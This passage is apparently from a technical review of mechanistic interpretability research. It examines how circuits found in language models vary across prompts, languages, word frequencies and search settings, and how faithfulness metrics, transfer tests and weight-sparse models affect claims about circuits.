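Franco and colleagues also translated IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese, and traced mGPT, a multilingual model, on 800 prompts in these languages and English. The active heads and MLP blocks were mostly the same in every language. But when the researchers compared signals, the circuits clustered first by name order and then by language. Spanish and Portuguese prompts mixed more than the others. The model thus uses some signals in all four languages and others mainly in one or two.

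Gemma 2 2B also reused most of its components across languages, but its circuits clustered by language without first dividing by name order. This agrees with the English experiment, in which name order did not clearly separate Gemma's circuits.

The circuits also tended to differ more between languages that were less closely related. For each of the six pairs of languages, the researchers averaged the distances between the circuits for corresponding prompts and compared the averages with measures from a database of language features. In mGPT, the correlation was 0.83 with differences in syntax and 0.88 with distance in the language family tree. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84.

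This result is based on only six pairs from four languages, and the researchers call it suggestive. Three of the four are Romance languages, so a contrast between English and the rest could produce much of the correlation. Spanish and Portuguese also share many words and parts of words, so their circuits might be similar because the model processes similar tokens rather than because it recognises similar grammar. Testing prompts that share a grammar but few tokens, or the reverse, would help to separate these explanations.

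### Parts, edges and signals

How much a circuit changes between prompts depends on whether one compares its components, its edges or its signals. Two small circuits show how these comparisons can give different results. The letters stand for components, and the numbers in brackets give the direction that carries each signal.

| Prompt | First edge | Second edge | Third edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | A → C (1) | B → C (3) | C → D (2) |
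| Second prompt | A → C (1) | B → D (4) | C → D (5) |

Both circuits contain the same four components, so their Jaccard index for parts is 1. They share two of four distinct edges, so their index for edges is 0.5. Only the edge from A to C uses the same direction in both, so their index for signals is 1/5, or 0.2. None of these figures alone describes how much the circuit has changed.

Circuits described in finer units can differ in more ways. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks, about 10,300 possible edges between them, and about 659,000 possible combinations of an edge and a direction. If a signal switches to another direction with nearly the same role, the strictest comparison counts this as a complete mismatch. Some of the variation between signals could therefore be noise, as with the neurons near the cut-off in Li and Subramani's experiments.

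Clustering indicates that much of the variation between prompts is not noise. Franco and colleagues grouped the same IOI circuits by their components, then by their edges, then by edges labelled with directions. The groups matched the prompt formats better at each step. If the finer labels had added only noise, the groups should have become less distinct. In GPT-2 small, the signals contain information about name order that a list of active heads largely leaves out.

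Comparing circuits part by part can also exaggerate their differences. In the typical BABA circuit, head (3,2) receives much the same destination signals as head (4,7) does in the typical ABBA circuit. A comparison of heads would count this as a change, although similar information directs attention in both cases. The same comparison would miss a change at head (9,9), where the head stays the same but the signals that direct it differ.

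## When different circuit graphs describe the same computation

The circuits for two prompts can share few edges even if the model handles both the same way. The search may select different edges because its scores are noisy, or because the model has several routes to the answer and a small circuit needs only one of them.

Suppose heads A and B both copy the answer to the final position on every prompt, and either is enough by itself. The ACDC algorithm tests edges one at a time. When it tests A's edge, B still supplies the answer, so ACDC removes A's edge. B's edge is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. On slightly different prompts, removing A's edge might change the output just enough for ACDC to keep it and remove B's edge instead. If the two circuits share eight other edges, their Jaccard index is 8/10, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses A for some prompts and B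 for others.

### Copying common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for such differences by varying how common the words in a prompt were while keeping the task the same. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target. Induction heads can do this whatever the words are, so there is no obvious reason for the mechanism to change.

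The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they appear in the Pythia models' training text. Each band had 703 lower-case words with the same mix of word lengths. A control condition drew on all four bands, with common words appearing more often. For each of these five conditions, the researchers generated three separate sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each set in five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits. The four larger models got at least 92.9% of the prompts right in every band. The smallest got between 30% and 67% right, so its circuits are less informative.

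The circuits differed between word-frequency bands, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were specialised. Two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were bigger. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. This asymmetry is probably because the bigger circuits contain most of the edges that the smaller ones use.

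To test whether the differences matter, the researchers started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, which they call the universal core. They then added the edges specific to one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. If the added edges were specialised, accuracy should rise mainly on their own band.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other conditions (points) |
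|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The overlaps are Jaccard indices. In the largest model, the added edges helped the other conditions 97% as much as they helped their own band, while the same number of random edges added only one point. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialisation".

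It is unclear which edges the test added. The researchers define them as edges found in only one condition, and report elsewhere that such edges contribute almost nothing once the more widely shared edges are in place. Yet the gains in the table equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuits, which suggests that the test added every edge outside the core. The main conclusion would still hold, because a circuit's edges outside the core help the other conditions almost as much as its own.

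By itself, the universal core recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Expanding the core to include every edge that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap to the full circuits in every model above 70 million parameters.

The universal core also contains the heads one would expect. In the largest model, it included all 25 heads that attended from the final position to the target word, and previous-token heads were over-represented in the core of every model. The band-specific edges more often involved attention sinks or heads with diffuse attention.

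Repeating the search on new prompts from the same band changed the circuits greatly. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. But a circuit found on one set of prompts worked as well on another set from the same band as on its own. Only 1% to 2% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three searches, so most of them cannot be a stable adaptation to rare or common words.

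Each circuit still had a small advantage on its own band, of 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to their use of corrupted prompts for ablation, because the advantage disappeared when they replaced the outputs with zeros. This evidence is weak for the larger models, whose accuracy fell almost to zero under zero ablation. With mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant, but in the largest model the gain on other conditions was only 66% of the gain on the circuit's own band, so slight specialisation remains possible.

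The researchers also replaced the residual-stream vector at the final position with the one from another prompt and checked whether the model then predicted the other prompt's target. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time, whether or not the prompts came from the same band. However, the swap worked best at late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in the 410-million-parameter model. By then, the vector may contain little more than the answer. The result shows that the model represents the answer in the same way across bands, but provides less evidence about how the model found it.

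Word frequency clearly affected one thing, how late the model settled on its final prediction. It settled 61% to 72% of the way through its layers for common words and 78% to 90% of the way through for rare ones, so the same mechanism can need more layers to produce a stable answer.

### Testing edges or whole components

The shared core would have looked very different under the usual evaluation method. In edge-level evaluation, only the edges in the circuit carry values from the clean run, and the others carry values from the corrupted run. Source-level evaluation is more generous because if a component has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit, all its outgoing edges carry clean values.

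Suppose a head has 50 outgoing edges and the search selects one of them. Edge-level evaluation keeps only that edge, while source-level evaluation keeps all 50, including the 49 that the search did not select. The source-level score therefore measures a much larger circuit than the one the researcher drew.

Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the universal core both ways. It scored higher under source-level evaluation, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, where accuracy was about 97% instead of about 12%. A researcher using only the source-level score would have taken the core for a nearly complete circuit.

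Two circuits with the same components but different edges can score equally well in a source-level evaluation because it restores the edges that distinguish them. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level scores as the main measure and treat source-level scores as an upper bound.

### A case with two different rules

The tests might have found no specialisation because they cannot detect it. As a positive control, the researchers built a task that requires two different rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines which rule applies. With one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token that followed it. With the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and give the answer it memorised for the last token during training.

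The researchers trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired only copying, while ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers impaired only the memorised answers. They ran the full set of circuit tests on those six models.

Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79 and worked on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. On average, edges specific to one rule slightly lowered accuracy on the other. The tests can therefore detect a real difference, at least when one rule depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks. The control does not show how small a difference the tests could detect, and two mechanisms in a language model may differ much less than these rules do.

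In a second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, the model had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject, with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. Edges specific to one frequency band helped the other bands 94% to 99% as much as their own, and the edges shared by most conditions recovered nearly all the accuracy. Circuits did significantly better on their own band in only one of the five models, by 1.9 points. But circuits for rare words were not consistently larger in this task, and the asymmetry in transfer reversed in four models. The researchers did not repeat the exchange of activations.

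These results do not refute the differences Franco and colleagues found between IOI prompts. The ACDC circuits here ignore token positions, so two conditions that used the same edge at different positions would still pass the transfer test. In a separate check on the copying task, the positions where shared edges mattered differed slightly more between bands than between repeated searches. Bayat Makou and colleagues also did not test for differences between features inside a component, so they could have missed a change in signals like the one at head (9,9) in GPT-2 small.

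The inputs also varied in different ways. In the copying task, the target and its earlier context stay in the same places in every prompt, but reversing the names in an IOI prompt changes where the answer is. A change in the model's procedure is more plausible when the answer moves than when one random word replaces another.

### How much the search varies

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) separated variation in the model's behavior across prompts from errors in the circuit search. They measured the exact effect of patching each edge of GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its average, so the same edge matters more on some prompts than on others. When they used edge attribution patching, which only estimates the effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

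They then searched for circuits with EAP-IG. Drawing 100 new samples, with repetition, from the same set of prompts gave circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The average for paraphrases leaves out the subject–verb agreement task, so paraphrasing does not necessarily affect circuits less than resampling does.

Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On the Greater-Than task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit with 28 edges and another found one with 10. The two circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet they disagreed with the full model on similar shares of prompts, 19% and 20%. The circuits for IOI also varied, but they disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their differences are weak evidence of how the model solves that task.

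Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, in which several explanations fit equally well even with unlimited data. More prompts or better estimates could reduce instability but would not resolve non-identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) demonstrated non-identifiability in small networks, where several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error and one circuit could have several valid interpretations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined larger, real models and found alternative circuits more often when the model's output was uncertain. It also found that zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

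Some of the instability comes from how EAP-IG calculates its scores, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, explain. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps. It multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, even if most of the change happened where the gradient was unusually large or small. Their method, CEAP, instead multiplies the change in each step by the gradient at that step:

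score = Σ_k g_k (a_(k+1) − a_k)

Here a_k is the activation at step k and g_k is the gradient of the output measure with respect to it. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 4 in the first of two steps and stays at 4 in the second. The gradient is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. CEAP gives a score of 1 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 4. EAP-IG gives 4 × 0.5 = 2, although the activation changed only while the gradient was 1. Across several models and tasks, circuits found with CEAP on different samples overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more.

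*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) disputes that the circuits found with different search settings for IOI in GPT-2 small are all valid descriptions of one mechanism. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings, 7,561 of which yielded a circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04 or less, and agreement in what the circuits did was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015). About 48% of the circuits lay mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones, so two analysts could easily give contradictory accounts of the same model.

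The overlap figure exaggerates the problem because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Two circuits of those sizes would have an index of only 0.001 even if the larger contained every edge of the smaller. Some circuits may also have been poor explanations, because one of the four acceptance measures rejected only 13 of 3,960 circuits and supplied over half of the final set. But when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still placed the behaviour in different layers (early, middle or late), compared with 38% for random circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits from one method, with settings fixed for each model, and checked that each circuit could perform the task. Their finding that such circuits are interchangeable may not extend to every circuit that a published method can produce.

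### Circuits for different wordings

Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that rewording a prompt can change the mechanism itself. They found a CEAP circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in several templates, for subject–verb agreement, IOI and Greater-Than. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges with each other, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially.

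This division is much sharper than the one between frequency bands, and random errors in the search would not produce it. But the evidence is mainly about overlap, and redundant routes could still lead the search to select one set of edges for some templates and another set for the rest. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, argued for comparing circuits by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour and not by overlap alone. Running each group's circuit on the other group's prompts would test whether the difference is real. Wu, Tonin and Cevher give one example that points to a real difference. When they patched a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs into a different prompt, the model favoured singular verbs.

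They also examined models trained to have very few nonzero weights, which might force different templates to share a circuit. The overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser, but so did the overlap between unrelated tasks, so the models may just have been using the same few components for more purposes.

### Circuits for a single question

Noise in the edge scores is a particular problem when a researcher has only one prompt. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, used EAP-IG to find circuits of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small. A task circuit for IOI recovered about 65% of the model's performance, but circuits for individual prompts recovered less than 50% on average. The task circuit's scores are averaged over many prompts, which reduces the influence of edges that score highly by chance. The scores also treat each edge separately, although some edges matter only in combination.

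Wu and Barez noticed that when the search failed on a prompt, a search on a similar prompt could find a circuit that worked for the original. They turned this into a method called Best-of-N sampling:

1. Collect nine paraphrases of the question. For IOI, the researchers used nine other IOI prompts.
2. Score the model's edges separately on the original and on each paraphrase.
3. Build a circuit of the chosen size from each set of scores, which gives ten circuits.
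4. Run all ten on the original question and keep the one that best reproduces the model's behaviour.

They also needed a different measure of faithfulness. The usual one compares the circuit's gain over the corrupted prompt with the model's gain, and can produce extreme values when the model's own gain is small. Their measure is

NDF = 1 − min(|L_M − L_C| / |L_M − L_M′|, 1)

L_M is the model's score on the question, L_C is the circuit's score, and L_M′ is the model's score on the corrupted question. If the model scores 3 on the question and 1 on the corrupted version, a circuit that scores 2.5 gets 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A circuit that scores 3.5 also gets 0.75, since its score is equally far from the model's. In this example, any circuit whose score differs from the model's by 2 or more gets 0.

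On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, Best-of-N found circuits in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct that scored about 0.6 on average with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's total. Searching on the original question alone took about 200,000 edges, or 52%, to reach the same score. So part of the apparent complexity of the model's computation came from the search method.

Choosing the best of ten circuits on the same question could favour one that matches the answer by luck, so Wu and Barez applied the same selection to random circuits on astronomy questions. The best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits exceeded 50,000 edges, so luck alone does not explain the result. They also switched off gender-related features found through the circuits for 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a gender bias. Switching off features from the best circuits reduced the bias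 by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for features from the worst circuits.

For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits, each with a target size of 500 edges: a task circuit, the circuit from the prompt itself, and circuits from five paraphrases. All seven shared only 66 edges. Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one from the original prompt. A researcher who had looked for a circuit using only that prompt would have missed those 23 edges, and might have concluded that the model did not use them on that prompt.

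### Testing a claim of real difference

A claim that a model uses different mechanisms for two kinds of prompt needs stronger evidence than two different graphs. Four tests address the alternatives:

- **Repeated extraction.** Researchers should find several circuits for each kind of prompt, using separate samples. The circuits should differ more between kinds than within one kind. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that most searches select. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under resampling exceeds 0.8.
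- **Transfer between conditions.** Each circuit should work better on its own kind of prompt than on the other. The test should keep only the selected edges and compare circuits of similar size, since larger circuits tend to transfer better. If the relevant words change places, it should also distinguish token positions.
- **Interchange of activations.** If both kinds of prompt represent a piece of information in the same way, moving its vector from one to the other should change the model's answer accordingly. Researchers should include layers where the model has not yet settled on the answer, because a swap near the end may reveal only that both mechanisms produce the same kind of output.
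- **A positive control.** The same tests should detect a difference in a case where other experiments have already established one. Otherwise, a negative result could mean that the tests are too weak.

Franco and colleagues' clusters partly meet the first test for the two name orders in IOI, since many separately traced circuits fall into groups by name order. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the study did not test whether circuits from one group work on the other. If a circuit for one order also worked on the other with its positions and signals kept distinct, the difference in the graphs would be much weaker evidence for two mechanisms.

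## What can be claimed of a circuit across a whole task

What follows from a transfer test depends on what researchers mean by "the circuit for" a task. The phrase can express at least four claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim about the circuit | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Its parts are enough to do the task on average | A good average score on new prompts, with a stated ablation method |
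| Its parts are enough on every prompt | Scores for individual prompts, and a deliberate search for failures |
| The model uses the same edges on every prompt | Circuits traced for separate prompts, and ablations showing that each edge matters on each of them |
| The same rule selects the edges on every prompt | A rule, stated in advance, that predicts the active edges on new prompts |

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour on every prompt without showing which edges the model uses. The full model is the extreme case, since it contains every edge.

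The edges can also change while the rule stays the same, or the reverse. If the two names in an IOI prompt are swapped, the edge that delivers the answer moves, but the model may still be following the rule "attend to the name that occurs once". Head (9,9) in GPT-2 small, however, copies the answer in both word orders, although different signals direct it in each.

### Combining the circuits of two prompt families

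Suppose a task has two families of prompts, A and B. The model uses 100 edges on each, and 60 of these are the same. A researcher who wants one circuit for the whole task could combine them in three ways:

- **Intersection.** Keeping only the shared edges gives a circuit of 60. It may fail on both families, because it lacks 40 of the edges that each one uses.
- **Union.** Keeping every edge gives a circuit of 60 + 40 + 40 = 140. It may work on both families but describes neither, since 40 of its edges are idle on any given prompt.
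- **Average.** The researcher could average the edge scores over all prompts and keep the top 100. Suppose 90% of the prompts come from A, and an edge scores 1 on prompts that use it and 0 on the rest. Shared edges then average 1, edges used only on A average 0.9, and edges used only on B average 0.1. The top 100 are exactly A's circuit.

The problem would be hard to see in the average score. If A's circuit has a faithfulness of 100% on A and 20% on B, its average over a mixture of 90% A and 10% B is 92%.

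*The Validation Gap* (2025) combines the circuits from eight templates of an arithmetic task with a soft intersection, a compromise between union and intersection. This method keeps an edge if the share of the templates' circuits containing it meets a threshold. The threshold used is the one that best balanced size against faithfulness. The combined circuit is a useful summary, but it does not specify which edges the model uses on which template.

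In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when the prompts come from two different tasks. In one experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, half the prompts were addition problems and half were entity-binding questions, which list objects in boxes and ask what a particular box contains. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

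| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on addition and entity binding as each task's own circuit, although neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. It was therefore largely a combination of two circuits, which could not be inferred from its high faithfulness.

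Task families with a smaller share of the prompts also did better than the 90/10 example suggests. When Rai and colleagues varied the proportions for GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a dedicated IOI circuit once IOI made up 30% of the prompts, and matched it at 40%. A circuit with 5% of the edges may be large enough for both tasks. But with a different scoring method, the circuit found from an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, so averaging can favour one task even when the mixture is balanced.

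### Variants of one task

The same researchers then compared variants of a single task. For IOI, these included prompts with three people, prompts in the passive voice, and prompts with letters instead of names. For 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models, they ran each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. Of the 21 IOI pairs, both circuits transferred in three and neither did in four.

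If a circuit for one task works on another but not the reverse, the first task's computation may include the second's. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit from additions of three numbers also worked for two numbers, but a circuit from additions of two numbers did not work for three. Transfer also depended on the position of the answer. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for questions about the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

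These tests provide stronger evidence of different mechanisms than comparing edges alone would. All the circuits had the same target size, and Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed only if the loss exceeded what a different sample of test prompts could produce. But this threshold does not account for variation in the circuit search. A second circuit from the same variant might also have done worse than the first, so some of the one-way failures may be noise.

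Wu, Tonin and Cevher draw a more pessimistic conclusion from their finding that templates use different circuits. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, they argue, a comprehensive circuit for it may be unattainable, and researchers cannot rely on an intervention that worked on known templates to work on new ones. Their warning about interventions is sound, but a task with unlimited prompts can still have a short description. For example, one rule describes induction on any sequence of random tokens.

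Some circuits also matter well beyond the prompts used to find them. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) describes a circuit for answering questions from a supplied text. Ablating it lowered accuracy on three other question-answering datasets far more than ablating a random circuit did. This shows that the model relies on those parts for many kinds of question, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient or that every question uses the same edges.

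### What an average score depends on

Even the claim that a circuit is sufficient on average depends on how researchers test it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in an ablation experiment, such as whether to ablate nodes or edges, which values to insert, and whether to treat token positions separately. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination.

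Retests of the IOI circuit, whose original faithfulness score was 87%, gave scores above 100% for some combinations of ablation choices and below 0% for others. Ablating edges gave higher scores than ablating nodes, while ablating every token position gave lower scores. The circuit was also more faithful on prompts that mention the subject first than on those that mention the indirect object first.

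The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%.

Miller and colleagues also used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions. Replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so the edge seems unnecessary. Replacing it with zeros removes the position information, and the program fails. Both results are correct, and whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the position counts as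 part of the task.

On individual prompts, the IOI circuit's faithfulness varied widely, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that these extreme values are mostly harmless because they tend to arise when the model's effect is close to zero. If the model's score changes by 0.01 between the corrupted and clean prompts and the circuit's changes by 0.21, faithfulness is 2,100%, although the two changes differ by only 0.2.

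In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the largest relative errors usually occurred on prompts where the model's effect was small, and the absolute errors tended to be smaller on those prompts. This is a good reason to report absolute errors as well. The finding does not show that the hand-built IOI circuit works on every prompt, because the circuits in this analysis came from an automated search.

### Searching for the worst prompts

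In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which three published circuits did worst. For each task, they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones and measured how far the circuit's predictions differed from the full model's. They used KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

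| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Completing Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The Greater-Than circuit did best. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. Many of the worst cases for IOI involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

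The test was harsher than the original one. The corrupted prompt could mention a different object and place from the clean prompt, so ablated components could introduce unrelated information. Seven of the ten worst cases for Python documentation used the same corrupted prompt, which pushed the circuit towards "file", a word that did not appear in the clean prompt. KL divergence also covers the whole vocabulary, whereas the usual IOI score compares only two names, so a large divergence does not always mean that the circuit chose the wrong name.

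Testing a circuit on randomly sampled prompts can put an upper bound on its failure rate. If the circuit fails on a share p of prompts, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. A researcher who sees no failure in 300 prompts can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

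The same result follows from a formula that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove for high percentiles. The formula requires independent samples, so they treat their million pairs of prompts as only 1,000 independent samples.

This limit applies only to the distribution that produced the prompts and to a definition of failure chosen beforehand. If one prompt in 1,000 mentions an unusual object and the circuit fails on all such prompts, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. The IOI test used only eight objects, so it could not detect failures on any others.

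More recent work aims for guarantees that cover every input in a region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls a circuit input-robust if

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

Here f_C is the circuit's output, f_G is the full model's, δ is the permitted error, and Z contains all inputs within a set distance of some chosen examples. Everything outside the circuit stays at a fixed value. Such a proof rules out failures that sampling might miss. However, Z covers only small numerical changes to the chosen examples, which suits images better than text. A new sentence template would normally fall outside Z.

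### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

Researchers can also test the algorithm that a circuit supposedly carries out. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this with two kinds of IOI prompts that repeat the name "Mary". An algorithm that discards repeated names should fail on both. One kind puts "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", and the other also adds "Mary sat on a bench".

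| Times "Mary" appears | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit still predicted "Mary", and by a larger margin than the full model did. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which made the task easier. In the original prompts only "John" is repeated, so the circuit detects repeated names only at the second "John". Ablating everything else removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated. In the full model, S-inhibition head (8,6) divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the circuit, it attends mainly to "John", so the name movers can still select "Mary".

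The researchers searched for new circuits on these prompts and found all the original heads again. The edges overlapped by 92% when "Mary" appeared twice and by 85% when she appeared three times, and the additional edges came from the added words. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. Its heads do, but the original circuit does not reproduce the model's behaviour on these prompts, and the original algorithm does not explain that behaviour.

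Accuracy alone does not show that a circuit is faithful to its model, because a circuit can be more accurate than the full model. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which adds stability guarantees to circuit discovery and tests the resulting circuits on shifted data, provides a recent example. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, its circuits reached an accuracy of 0.95 with about a third of the model, compared with 0.83 for a larger baseline circuit and 0.78 for the full model. Such circuits may be useful and stable, but they cannot reproduce all of the model's mistakes.

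### Descriptions that do not depend on the prompt

Describing the weights is one way to avoid choosing a set of prompts, because a head's QK and OV matrices are the same on every prompt. But these matrices describe only possible connections, and the prompt determines which ones the model uses.

Replacement models, such as those used to build attribution graphs, allow a similar description of features. The direct weight between two features excludes every path through an attention head. It is the same on every prompt, but it covers only effects within one token position. A map of these weights alone would contain no path from the first "Sally" to the end of the "Aunt Sally" prompt.

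Many of the direct weights are also misleading. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so unrelated features can have large weights between them by accident, even if they never occur together and so never affect each other. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes these weights as quite noisy and notes that researchers have to trace individual prompts to get clean circuits.

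### Training models with fewer connections

Gao and colleagues instead trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right type of quotation mark. Averaged over the tasks, these circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

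The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which is small enough to describe completely. An early MLP block produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One marks the token as a quotation mark, and the other indicates whether it is single or double. A head in a later layer uses the first signal as a key and the second as a value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

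The nonzero weights are the same for every prompt, but the head attends to the position where the string begins, which may be position 5 in one prompt and position 20 in another. Sparse weights thus reduce the number of possible connections between components without fixing which token positions are connected.

These models do not guarantee one circuit per task either. Wu, Tonin and Cevher tested them on closing quotation marks and found that they still used different circuits for different templates. Gao and colleagues are confident in their explanation for their own task distribution, which is a narrower claim than one circuit for the whole task.

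Single weights may still be easier to understand in such models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models. However, knowing what a weight does is not enough to tell when its input is active.

Training for sparse attention directly reduces the number of links between tokens. If every token in a 14-token prompt attends to only one token, a head has 14 active links out of a possible 105. But queries and keys still determine which links are active, so another prompt of the same length can have a different set of 14.

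*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* also compared the sparse version of GPT-2 with the original on IOI and Greater-Than. The most important heads overlapped only partly, and the attention links overlapped more than chance would predict, but only to a limited extent. The additional training had therefore reorganised the computation as well as removed weak links, so a circuit from the sparse model does not necessarily explain the original.

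Both approaches have practical limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that sparse-attention models keep nearly all of their performance but require additional training. Gao and colleagues report that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and they doubt that weight-sparse models will ever match the most capable models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the quotation type and mapped that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

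### Rules for when an edge is active

If the edges change between prompts, a description of the whole task can state when each edge is active. For an induction head, an edge runs from source position s to destination position d if the token before s matches the token at d. Readers can use this rule to predict which positions the head connects on any prompt, without a fixed list of positions.

A more general rule is that a head attends from a destination token to a source token when the destination has a certain feature, the source has a matching one, and no other token scores much higher. The attribution methods for single prompts can suggest the first two conditions, but checking the third requires examining the whole prompt.

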